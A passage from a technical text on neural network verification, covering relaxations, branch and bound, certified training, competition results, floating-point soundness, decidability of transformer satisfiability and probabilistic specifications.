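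The barrier for one convex set per layer limits what can be proved about a particular network. The results of Mirman and colleagues and of Baader and colleagues are much stronger, because they show that for some functions no network can be proved to meet its specification.

As a function of $x$, the network for $\min(h_1, h_2)$ is the constant 0. A network with every weight set to zero computes the same function, and plain intervals bound that network exactly. The function is therefore easy to bound, and the difficulty came entirely from how the first network computed it.

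One can also deliberately make a network harder to verify. In Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, one set of test problems comes from a tool called Relusplitter. It takes a network and a property, and produces a second network that computes the same function but has more ReLUs that can be either active or inactive on the permitted inputs. The property is harder to prove for the second network.

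In the other direction, Mao and colleagues prove that for any network and any one convex input region, an equivalent network exists that a layerwise multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction clips the output to its true range. On the unit square, a clipped version of the maximum is

$$1 - \max\bigl(1 - \max(x_2 + \max(x_1 - x_2, 0),\, 0),\, 0\bigr).$$

The inner part still gets the interval [0, 2], but the two outer steps cut it down to [0, 1].

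Plain intervals also get the exact answer here, which weakens the contrast Mao and colleagues draw with the negative result for single-neuron relaxations. They fix one input region in advance, whereas Baader and colleagues require a single network to work for every box. On the smaller square from 0 to 0.5, where the true maximum is 0.5, intervals give the clipped network an upper bound of 1 and the triangle relaxation gives 0.75. The unclipped network for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is better evidence for multi-neuron relaxations, since a joint constraint makes its bound exact on every input box.

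Clipping does not help verify an existing network, because it requires the exact output range, which is what verification is meant to find. Splitting the problem is more useful to an engineer who must verify a trained network. If the network has not been trained yet, the engineer can also choose one that suits the verifier.

### Splitting the problem

*Branch and bound* combines a cheap enclosure with case distinctions. In its usual form for ReLU networks it works as follows:

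1. The verifier computes bounds for the whole problem. If they prove the property, it stops.
2. Otherwise it picks a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, and creates two subproblems, one for each case.
3. It treats each subproblem in the same way.
4. If it finds an input that violates the property, it reports a counterexample. If it closes every subproblem, it has a proof.

In the network for $\min(h_1, h_2)$, one split at $x = 0$ is enough for the triangle relaxation to prove that the output is 0. When $x$ is positive, $h_2$ is 0 and $h_1 - h_2$ is $x$. The last ReLU passes it through, and the output is $x - x = 0$. When $x$ is negative, $h_1$ is 0, the last ReLU returns 0, and so does the network. Each half of the L is convex, so handling the halves separately adds no spurious points between them.

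With the same split, interval analysis can prove that $|x|$ is at most 1. The split is not enough to prove the bound on the minimum, because for positive $x$ the analysis still subtracts one copy of [0, 1] from another and gets [−1, 1]. Cutting the positive inputs into 100 pieces would lower the upper bound to 0.01, but no finite number of pieces would lower it to 0.

With the triangle relaxation, the method is complete because the bounds are exact once every ReLU has a fixed state. In the worst case, though, the verifier must go through all $2^n$ combinations of states for $n$ ReLUs.

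Tighter enclosures can reduce the number of splits a verifier needs. Mao and colleagues prove that with the tightest layerwise relaxation, the worst-case number of subproblems is never higher than with a single-neuron relaxation, and for one constructed network it is exponentially lower than with DeepPoly. But each subproblem then takes much longer to solve, and they leave practical algorithms to future work.

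The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, mostly relies on large numbers of enclosures that are quick to compute. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), it computes CROWN-style bounds on graphics processors, adjusts the slopes of the lower bounds by gradient ascent, and adds linear constraints that rule out impossible combinations. A technique new in 2025 discards parts of subproblems early. It cut the running time by more than half when its developers verified the stability of neural controllers.

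A set of 1,080 problems about chatbots shows how much splitting adds. Each problem asks whether a small classifier gives the same label to a whole region of sentence embeddings. The 2026 competition included a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and computes α-CROWN bounds but never splits, and it proved 161 of the properties. The two leading tools, which do split, proved 418 and refuted the other 662. The bounds alone therefore failed to prove more than half of the true properties, even though the networks have only 128 hidden units. The refutations also matter for the embedding gap, because the classifier gave some point the wrong label in 61% of the regions built from paraphrases of a sentence.

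### Training networks that suit the verifier

*Certified training* computes an upper bound on the worst error within a region around each training example and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. The network therefore learns both to classify and to produce outputs that are easy to enclose tightly in a set.

The best training methods rely on intervals, the loosest enclosure, even though one would expect tighter enclosures to give better networks. Baader and colleagues cite work that traces this to optimisation. With tighter relaxations, the quantity to be minimised jumps or changes too much when the weights change slightly, so training goes badly. Intervals give a smoother target, but they also restrict the network severely, which reduces accuracy.

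Some figures for this cost come from six image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe. The researcher who contributed them trained them with a recent method of this kind and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For four of them the results were:

| Images and permitted change per pixel | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
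|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks had passed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2021. Networks with a provable guarantee against changes of 8/255, which a person would barely notice, are almost 40 percentage points less accurate.

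The wide network in the second row may be more robust than the narrower one above it, even though a smaller share of its images has been proved robust. If all its undecided images turned out to be robust, its share would be 74.6%, while the narrower network's could be at most 72.6%. Better training has produced networks that are more accurate and possibly more robust, but proofs about them take too long.

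### What verifiers can handle today

The largest network in both the 2025 and 2026 competitions was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which is small compared with current language models. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, and three other tools proved 15 or 16. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change.

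Size turns out to be a poor guide to difficulty. These are α,β-CROWN's results on a selection of the 2026 problems:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
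| Traffic-sign classifiers with weights of ±1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |

Transformers multiply computed quantities together and apply the softmax function, and both steps are harder to enclose than a ReLU. The percentages also depend on the choice of problems. The problem sets for the transformers and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers exclude images that a simple CROWN-style method could already handle, so the table understates what a verifier would achieve on ordinary test images.

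Progress on ACAS Xu is easier to judge because the networks and properties have not changed. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Verifiers can now also compare two runs of these networks. Five tools could handle a new set of 50 monotonicity queries, which only VNN-LIB 2.0 can express, and four of them refuted all 50.

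α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 and received no penalty for a wrong answer. Its two developers made it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8.

A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one, or a claimed violation without a valid counterexample, loses 150. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 of these penalties, and α,β-CROWN received one. The organisers can detect that a tool has wrongly reported a property as true only if another tool finds a counterexample or the people who set the problem already know the answer. One set of problems therefore contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods, and α,β-CROWN received its penalty on that set.

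The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had already removed nearly every image with a known adversarial example, so a verifier that wrongly answers "true" there runs little risk of a penalty. ACT took first place on this benchmark by claiming to have proved all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but it received ten penalties on other problems. Nobody has refuted its 200 claims, but the competition gives little reason to believe them all. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose requiring every "true" to come with a proof that a separate program can check, which would settle such cases.

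## Real numbers, machine numbers and decidability

A proof is about one particular mathematical object, even when a separate program has checked it. The enclosures in the previous section treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the running program rounds. Whether any algorithm can decide if the network meets its specification can depend on which of these two the specification describes.

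### One set of weights, three objects

Computers usually run networks in *floating-point arithmetic*, which stores a number as a fixed count of significant binary digits and an exponent. The 64-bit format has 53 significant digits. It can store every whole number up to $2^{53}$, about nine quadrillion, but just above that only every second one. So $2^{53} + 1$ has no exact representation, and the usual rounding rule turns it into $2^{53}$. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the operations:

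$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

The same effect occurs on a smaller scale with ordinary numbers. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding them from right to left gives 0.6.

A unit in a large network may add thousands of products, and its weights do not fix the order. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, the order depends on the processor, the memory size, the software library and its optimisations, and even on how many inputs the program handles at once. Parallel hardware can change it from one run to the next. Naming a number type in a query, such as `float32`, doesn't fix the order either. One set of weights therefore defines three objects:

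| Object | What it returns for one input | Sum of $2^{53}$, 1 and $-2^{53}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Real-number function | The exact value | 1 |
| Fixed-order program | One rounded value | 0, if it adds from left to right |
| Deployed system | Any value that some possible order produces | 0 or 1 |

*No Soundness in the Real World* defines $r(x)$ as the set of outputs the deployed system can produce on input $x$, and requires the property to hold for every output in that set. The inputs range only over numbers the machine can store, so there are fewer to cover than for the real-number function, but each can have more than one output.

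### Proofs that fail on the running program

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the difference between real and machine arithmetic can invalidate a robustness proof. They verified image classifiers trained to be robust with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and ran them with five implementations of the same convolution step, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. For each implementation, they found pairs of images that were within the permitted distance of each other but were put in different classes, although the verifier had ruled out such pairs.

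They also changed a single pixel by at most one millionth, and the scores jumped irregularly. No ReLU changed state, so rounding alone caused the jumps. Because the implementations round differently, each has its own set of failing images.

MIPVerify's solver also computes in floating point. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that giving the verifier exact arithmetic would not fix the problem. Exact arithmetic gives a better proof about the real-number function, but the deployed network does not compute that function unless it also uses exact arithmetic.

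*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and that its developers had formally proved correct. The paper reports inputs that this certifier still certified as robust, although the 32-bit network classified a neighbouring input differently.

How much this matters depends on the network. The failures Murray found on ordinarily trained networks occurred at distances between roughly $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, far smaller than any change that matters in practice. He found no failures when he searched around certified test images at the usual distances, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits. With 16-bit numbers, the failures began at distances of about $4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-3}$, so the safety margin shrinks as number formats use fewer bits.

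A network from an untrusted supplier is more worrying. *No Soundness in the Real World* reports networks that classify 98.11% of test images correctly in one computing environment and 0.11% in another. The paper tests ten configurations of well-known verifiers on four such networks. All ten detected the bad behaviour in one network, four detected it in another, and none detected it in the other two. One of the undetected networks never misbehaved in any of the eight tested environments that varied the order of operations, so expecting verifiers to detect it is a high standard. The other misbehaved simply because the program used a different precision from the verifier.

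### What outward rounding proves

A verifier can protect its bounds from its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Murray names PyRAT as a verifier that does this. He lists α,β-CROWN among those that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

Outward rounding guarantees that the verifier's interval contains the exact real result, but the interval can miss a program's output if the program adds in a different order. For the sum of $2^{53}$, 1 and $-2^{53}$, a verifier that adds from left to right encloses $2^{53} + 1$ in the interval $[2^{53}, 2^{53} + 2]$, and subtracting $2^{53}$ leaves $[0, 2]$. This contains the exact value 1 and both values that a program might return. If the verifier computes $2^{53} - 2^{53}$ first, it gets exactly 0, and adding 1 gives $[1, 1]$. That interval is correct for the real-number function,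 but it excludes the 0 returned by a program that adds from left to right.

*No Soundness in the Real World* proves the general version. An interval computed with outward rounding always contains the exact value, whatever order of operations the verifier uses. It also contains the output of a fixed-order program if the verifier follows that program's order, precision and rounding rule. But if the program's order can vary freely, the interval is too narrow to contain the output for some order and some input. Zonotopes and CROWN-style bounds fail in the same way, because a sum of constants has no relations between variables that could tighten the bounds.

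A verifier could look for the order of addition that gives the lowest result and use it. Adding the numbers in decreasing order does not always give the lowest result, and neither does sorting them by absolute value. The paper conjectures that finding the right order is NP-hard.

Another option is to use fixed-point arithmetic. Fixed-point numbers are whole numbers with an agreed position for the decimal point, so adding them gives the same result in every order unless a sum grows too large for the format. Jia and Rinard mention fixed-point networks as a way to avoid the problem, as does *No Soundness in the Real World*.

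### Verifying the network as C code

An engineer can also write the network as a C program and check it with a verifier made for ordinary software. These verifiers model machine numbers bit by bit, and the source code fixes the order of operations, so the proof applies to the program with that order.

The difference between real and machine arithmetic matters even for a single activation function. SoftSign, defined as $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases on real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15, but about 0.93749994 for an input of roughly 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the second input gives a number just above 16, where 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as they are near 15. The sum rounds up, which makes the fraction slightly too small. A proof that SoftSign is monotone on real numbers therefore does not apply to the 32-bit program.

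This example comes from Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They assembled 912 C programs, from single functions up to networks with 170,000 parameters, and gave eight software verifiers 900 seconds per program. About half the programs satisfy their property. For functions with one input, the researchers determined the right answer by trying every 32-bit number.

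On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. So more than a fifth of the definite answers were wrong, although four of the eight tools made no mistakes. CBMC gave the most right answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, got 162 right and none wrong.

The tools did best on individual layers, where they got 42% right. Of 331 problems on small networks converted from VNN-COMP, CBMC solved 80 and the other tools solved none. Progress hasn't been steady. A 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs but made ten mistakes, while the 2026 version made none but solved only 114.

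C code also leaves some details open, because functions such as the exponential come from a library and the language doesn't fix the last digits of their results. Supplying the code for these functions removed nearly all of two tools' wrong answers on the affected programs, but other tools produced fewer results because they had more code to analyse. For now, this approach suits small networks on microcontrollers, where engineers already deploy plain C.

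### Lipschitz certificates with an allowance for rounding

Murray's method needs much less computation. It starts from the Lipschitz bounds that Leino and colleagues use, applied to the *margin* $m(x)$, the winning score minus a rival's. If the margin has Lipschitz bound $K$ and $m(x) > K\varepsilon$, then in real arithmetic the predicted class cannot change within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

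This argument does not carry over to the rounded program. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no limit of the form "$K$ times the distance" describes it. Murray therefore applies the Lipschitz bound only to the real-number function, and pays for the rounding separately. If $\hat m(x)$ is the margin of the program's outputs, the condition becomes

$$\hat m(x) - K\varepsilon - E_0 - E_\varepsilon > 0.$$

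Here $E_0$ bounds the rounding error at $x$, and $E_\varepsilon$ bounds it at every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The proof compares the program with the real-number function at $x$, then uses $K$ to compare that function's values at $x$ and a neighbouring input, and finally compares the function with the program at the neighbouring input.

In the large-or-small classifier, the margin of "large" at $x = 0.8$ is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and $K$ is 2. For $\varepsilon = 0.25$, subtracting $K\varepsilon = 0.5$ from the margin leaves 0.1, so the certificate holds if the two rounding allowances add up to less than 0.1.

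The allowances come from a calculation that runs forward through the layers. Each layer magnifies the error it receives and adds some of its own. For a sum of $n$ products, the new error is at most

$$\bigl((1+u)^n - 1\bigr) \sum_i |w_i x_i|,$$

apart from a minute term for numbers close to zero. The constant $u$ is $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers and $2^{-53}$ for 64-bit ones. The method also checks that no number grows too large for the format.

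This limit holds for every order of addition. For the sum of $2^{53}$, 1 and $-2^{53}$, it allows an error of about 6, so the range from −5 to 7 covers both 0 and 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* predicted that verifying deployed systems would take a prohibitive amount of computation without strong assumptions about the environment. For plain sums, a loose limit makes it unnecessary to search for the worst order. The method still assumes that the chip doesn't merge operations into one step or use special hardware routines, and Murray's machine-checked proof covers only one order of addition.

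The cost of the allowance varies a great deal. These are the shares of test inputs certified as robust with 32-bit numbers:

| Data | Real-number function | Program, worst-case allowance | Program, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| HIGGS particle collisions | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
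| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network with 64-bit numbers and measured how far the 32-bit values differed from the 64-bit ones. This measurement replaces part of the worst-case calculation.

The loss is larger on CIFAR-10 than on EMNIST because rounding errors grow with the norm of the input vector. The norm of the CIFAR-10 vectors is about 207 times the size of the change the network has to tolerate, against 35 times for EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point. On average, the rounding allowance for CIFAR-10 was slightly larger than the Lipschitz term $K\varepsilon$.

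Allowing for rounding did not reduce certified accuracy with 64-bit numbers, but with 16-bit numbers the method could not certify any inputs. Each input took a few milliseconds on a laptop. The comparison tool, a version of DeepPoly that accounts for rounding, did well on MNIST but kept between 1.3% and 70% of its certified accuracy on the other four image networks, even under settings that favoured it. Murray proved his theory in a proof assistant, but the Python program that issues the certificates has no such proof.

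### Questions that an algorithm can settle

Rounding complicates proofs, but limited precision makes some questions easier in principle. A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. Verification of ReLU networks on real numbers is decidable because branch and bound is such an algorithm.

According to Bollig, without activation functions a computer can search for a violating input in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With ReLUs, deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether none exists is coNP-complete. A counterexample is therefore quick to check once found, but a safe network may have no short proof of safety.

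A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle, and Manino and colleagues generate test problems this way. An input $a$ between 0 and 1 satisfies $a - \max(2a - 1, 0) = 0$ only if it is 0 or 1, so it can stand for "false" or "true". The unit $\max(1 - a - b, 0)$ then equals 1 when "$a$ or $b$" is false, and 0 otherwise. With enough such units, checking whether the output can reach a certain value is the same as checking whether the puzzle has a solution.

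Nobody knows whether the real-number problem is decidable for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, which contain the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac et al., 2023) proves that it is decidable if and only if the theory of real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentials is decidable. The logician Alfred Tarski asked whether that theory is decidable, and the question is still open.

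*Verisig* (2018), a paper on neural controllers, shows that verification of sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. The paper also describes a weaker problem that algorithms can already solve, in which the answer need only be right up to a small numerical tolerance.

On a computer, the question is no longer open for a program that runs its operations in a fixed order on a fixed number of inputs, because there are finitely many possible inputs and a checker could try them all. This is practical for one 32-bit input, which has about 4.3 billion values. The five 32-bit inputs of an ACAS Xu network have $2^{160}$ combinations, or about $10^{48}$, which is too many to try, so decidability does not help in practice.

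### Texts of any length

A network that reads texts of any length has infinitely many possible inputs, so they cannot all be tested. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformer encoders that read a text and either accept or reject it. The *satisfiability* problem is to decide whether an encoder accepts at least one text. Many verification questions have this form, such as whether a filter ever accepts a message that lacks a required value.

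In the idealised setting, the encoder computes without rounding and receives each symbol's position as a number that can grow without limit. Its attention step, which lets one position read information from others, uses *hardmax*, meaning that it reads only from the positions with the highest score. Satisfiability is undecidable for such encoders, so no algorithm can determine it correctly for all of them.

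The proof uses a puzzle with square tiles. The player must fill a triangle of any size, with one tile in row 1, two in row 2, and so on. The tiles at the start and the end are given, and the rules restrict which tiles may lie next to each other and which may lie below which. No algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether a solution exists.

A solution can be written row by row as a text. A tile's neighbour in the same row is then the next symbol, and the tile below a tile in row $r$ comes $r$ places after it. The encoder computes the row and column from the position number, uses attention to read both neighbours, and accepts if every rule holds. An algorithm that could decide whether the encoder accepts at least one text would therefore solve the tile puzzle.

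The problem stays undecidable even if the encoder's precision is limited to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, because this is enough to distinguish all the positions.

Whether an encoder accepts any text at all becomes decidable when the number of bits is fixed for texts of every length. Suppose the arithmetic stores whole numbers only up to 255 and replaces anything larger with 255. Positions 300 and 400 are then both stored as 255, and the encoder can no longer find the tile exactly 300 places ahead. In general, $b$ bits can represent at most $2^b$ values, so position information must eventually repeat or stop changing, and attention can make only limited distinctions. Sälzer and colleagues show that a sufficiently long text then contains a stretch that one can remove without changing the encoder's answer. So if the encoder accepts any text, it accepts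 one below a known length, and an algorithm has to check only finitely many texts.

That length can be exponential in the size of the encoder. With periodic position information, as in many practical models, the problem is in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. With arbitrary position information, it is *NEXPTIME-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in that class. This is because $b$ bits are enough to number exponentially many positions, so the encoder can still check an exponentially large triangle of tiles. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

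Limiting the length of the text also makes satisfiability decidable. The problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, so that the input grows with the permitted length. It is NEXPTIME-complete if the limit is written in ordinary digits, where seven digits are enough to allow texts of 1,000,000 symbols.

Similar results hold for other models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that satisfiability is decidable but EXPSPACE-complete for transformers whose attention always picks exactly one position. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) studies networks that read a text one symbol at a time while updating an internal state. It obtains decidable cases from the same two restrictions, limited text length and fixed-width arithmetic.

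| Network | Numbers | Inputs | Status of the general problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Real | Fixed number | Decidable; proving a property is coNP-complete |
| Network with sigmoid or tanh | Real | Fixed number | Unknown |
| Hardmax encoder | Exact, or precision that grows with the text | Texts of any length | Undecidable |
| The same encoder | Exact | Texts up to a given length | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
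| Encoder with softmax or hardmax | Fixed width | Texts of any length | Decidable; NEXPTIME-hard with arbitrary position information |

The undecidability proof depends on hardmax, and Sälzer and colleagues left open whether it extends to softmax, which practical transformers use. The proof rules out only a fully automatic verifier that is both sound and complete for every encoder in the class. A sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" is still possible, and so is a proof about one particular encoder. Since practical models accept texts only up to some maximum length, the computation a search requires becomes a problem for their developers before undecidability does.

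## Abstracting probability distributions

Every property so far has had to hold on all permitted inputs. Many trained networks violate such a property on a small share of them, and a verifier can then only answer "false". A *probabilistic specification* limits the size of that share. For a network $f$, a distribution $D$ over its inputs and a limit $\delta$, it requires

$$P_{x \sim D}\bigl(f(x) \text{ violates the property}\bigr) \le \delta.$$

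The property "$y$ is at most 0.85" is false for the example network $y = |x|$ on [−1, 1], because $x = 0.9$ is a counterexample. If $x$ is uniform on that interval, the violating inputs, which are below −0.85 or above 0.85, have a total probability of 0.15. The probabilistic specification therefore holds for $\delta = 0.2$ and fails for $\delta = 0.1$.

A specification can also combine several probabilities. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, give the example of *demographic parity*:

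$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{disadvantaged})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{advantaged})} \ge \gamma,$$

where 0.8 is a common choice for $\gamma$. Suppose a verifier has proved that the upper rate lies between 0.42 and 0.46 and the lower one between 0.50 and 0.52. The ratio is then at least 0.42/0.52, or about 0.81, and the specification holds. Withholding the sensitive attribute, which is enough for individual fairness, does not guarantee this ratio.

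### When to ask for a rate

A talk at a seminar of SIPTA, a society for research on imprecise probability, compares three questions about one small network. The inputs are $a$, between −2 and 2, and $b$, between −1 and 1. The hidden units are $u = \max(a-b, 0)$ and $v = \max(a+b, 0)$, and the outputs are $u - v$ and $u + v$. The questions all concern the event that $u - v \le -2$ and $u + v \ge 2$, which we can treat as unsafe.

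The worst-case question is whether the unsafe event can happen. It can, since $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1$ give $u = 0.5$ and $v = 2.5$. But algebra shows that it happens only when $b$ is exactly 1, so its probability is zero if both inputs are uniform.

In the third question, the inputs follow normal distributions with partly unknown parameters. The standard deviation of $a$ is between 0.5 and 0.66, and the mean of $b$ is between 0 and 1. If the distributions are not truncated at the input limits, the probability of the unsafe event is about 7% at one end of these ranges and below 0.01% at the other.

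A worst-case property is appropriate when an attacker may choose the inputs, because the attacker will look for those with $b = 1$, or when a single failure is unacceptable. A rate makes sense when nobody chooses the inputs and occasional failures are tolerable, or when the requirement is itself about rates, as demographic parity is.

Low violation rates are easy to misread. A camera network that processes 30 images a second with a violation rate of 0.1% commits a violation every 33 seconds on average. Those violations could also all come from one rare kind of situation in which the network always fails.

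### The distribution of the output

When the input is random, the output is random too. Its distribution is the *pushforward* of $D$ through $f$. The probability it gives to a set $B$ of outputs is the probability that $D$ gives to the inputs that $f$ maps into $B$:

$$P(y \in B) = D\bigl(\{x : f(x) \in B\}\bigr).$$

For the example network, the pushforward is simple because $y$ is uniform on [0, 1]. But no density curve describes the distribution of the hidden unit $h_1$, which equals exactly 0 with probability 0.5 and is otherwise uniform on [0, 1].

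The output distribution of a larger network rarely has a usable formula. A weighted sum of independent normal inputs is again normal, but a ReLU turns the negative part of that distribution into a spike at zero. The next layer adds up many such dependent quantities, and the result belongs to no standard family. An exact formula would need a separate term for each of the network's linear regions, and there can be exponentially many.

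Even a single probability is hard to compute. Finding an input that violates the specification is like finding one solution to a logic puzzle, but computing the probability of a violation requires something like counting all of them. Boetius and colleagues explain that this problem is *#P-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as every counting problem of this kind.

One shortcut is to compute each unit's distribution separately, ignoring the dependence between units. In the example network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the same distribution. What can we conclude about $P(y > 0.85)$ from these distributions alone?

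- It is at least 0.075, because $h_1$ exceeds 0.85 with that probability and $h_2$ is never negative.
- It is at most 0.575. If $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 0.85, then $h_1$ exceeds 0.4 or $h_2$ exceeds 0.45, and these two events have probabilities 0.3 and 0.275.

The two separate distributions allow no tighter bounds, because some way of pairing $h_1$ with $h_2$ reaches 0.075 and others come arbitrarily close to 0.575. The range [0.075, 0.575] contains the true value of 0.15 but is too wide to be very informative. Assuming the units are independent would give a single incorrect value of about 0.235.

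### Adding up cells

A more reliable method works on the inputs, whose distribution is known. It divides the input region into cells and bounds the network's output over each one. The lower bound on the probability of violation is the total probability of the cells where the property is shown to fail throughout. The upper bound adds the probability of the undecided cells, and cells where the property is shown to hold throughout count toward neither bound.

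Cells of width 0.5 divide the example network's input space into four cells, each with probability 0.25. The property holds on the two inner cells, where $y$ is at most 0.5. It is undecided on the two outer cells, where $y$ ranges from 0.5 to 1. The violation probability therefore lies in [0, 0.5].

With cells of width 0.1, each cell has probability 0.05. The property fails on the outermost cell on each side, where $y$ is at least 0.9. The next cell on each side is undecided because $y$ ranges from 0.8 to 0.9. The bounds are now [0.1, 0.2].

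Boetius and colleagues refine only the cells that matter, using a form of branch and bound:

1. Start with the whole input region as one cell, and with the bounds 0 and 1.
2. Select the undecided cells with the highest probability and compute CROWN bounds on the output over each.
3. Where the property fails throughout a cell, add the cell's probability to the lower bound. Where it holds throughout, subtract the probability from the upper bound.
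4. Split the other selected cells in two and repeat, until the bounds prove or refute the specification.

The algorithm splits the inputs so that every cell stays a box, because splitting on the state of a ReLU would create irregular regions whose probabilities are hard to compute. The input distribution must have a formula for the probability of a box. Most standard distributions of one variable have one, and so do Bayesian networks, which record which variables depend on which. An extra linear layer in front of the network handles correlated normal inputs by producing them from independent ones.

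The algorithm handles inputs without an upper limit by cutting their range at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the remaining tail has negligible probability.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the method is sound and, with suitable rules for choosing and splitting cells, also complete, except in borderline cases. The specification "$P(y > 0.85) \le 0.15$" is a borderline case. It is true, but repeated halving never cuts exactly at 0.85, so some undecided cell always keeps the upper bound above 0.15. With a limit of 0.151, the method can verify the specification. The soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, and Boetius and colleagues leave rounding errors to future work.

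Their results on Property 2 of ACAS Xu show how the bounds tighten. Property 2 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower, and it forbids the network from rating "clear of conflict" as the worst of the five advisories. Several networks violate it, and these are the bounds on the share of the input region where they do so:

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact share, from another tool |
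|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43%, after 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15%, after 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20%, after 4 h 35 min |

For network 4,3, the method proved a limit of 3% within ten seconds and refuted a limit of 1% within an hour, on a desktop without a graphics processor. In another test on ACAS Xu, it bounded 125 probabilities of particular advisories near 25 reference inputs. It took 21 seconds on average and 209 at most, while an older tool averaged 33 minutes per problem on better hardware.

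ACAS Xu has only five inputs, and the number of inputs limits this approach. Boetius and colleagues built a series of fairness problems from US census data, with one to eight inputs and ten hidden units. The algorithm solved each problem with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes, but reached the one-hour time limit on the one with eight. The inputs in that problem are all discrete, with 2.4 billion possible combinations.

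With four inputs, adding hidden units hardly changed the running time for networks with up to 10,000 of them, although the larger networks had not learned anything more complicated. The method as it stands is infeasible for images, because splitting each pixel's range in half once gives $2^{784}$ cells for a 28 by 28 image.

### Estimates on a grid

Ordinary abstract interpretation guarantees that its result encloses every case. Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) give up this guarantee in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*. Their version aims at the average case, and they describe it as "not safe".

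Their method uses two linear maps. The first adds up the probability inside each grid cell, which discards the details within the cell. Because those details are lost, the second map goes from cells back to points by spreading each cell's probability evenly. It is the *Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse* of the first map, roughly the linear map that comes closest to undoing it. To push a distribution through a layer, the method spreads out each cell's probability, applies the layer to the points, and adds up the probability in each cell again.

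In a small example, two inputs take integer values from −3 to 3, all equally likely. Two hidden units both compute $\max(x_1 + x_2, 0)$, and the abstraction keeps only whether each number is negative, zero or positive. The method gives a probability of 4/7 that both units are zero and 3/7 that both are positive. These probabilities are exact only because the inputs are spread evenly within each category.

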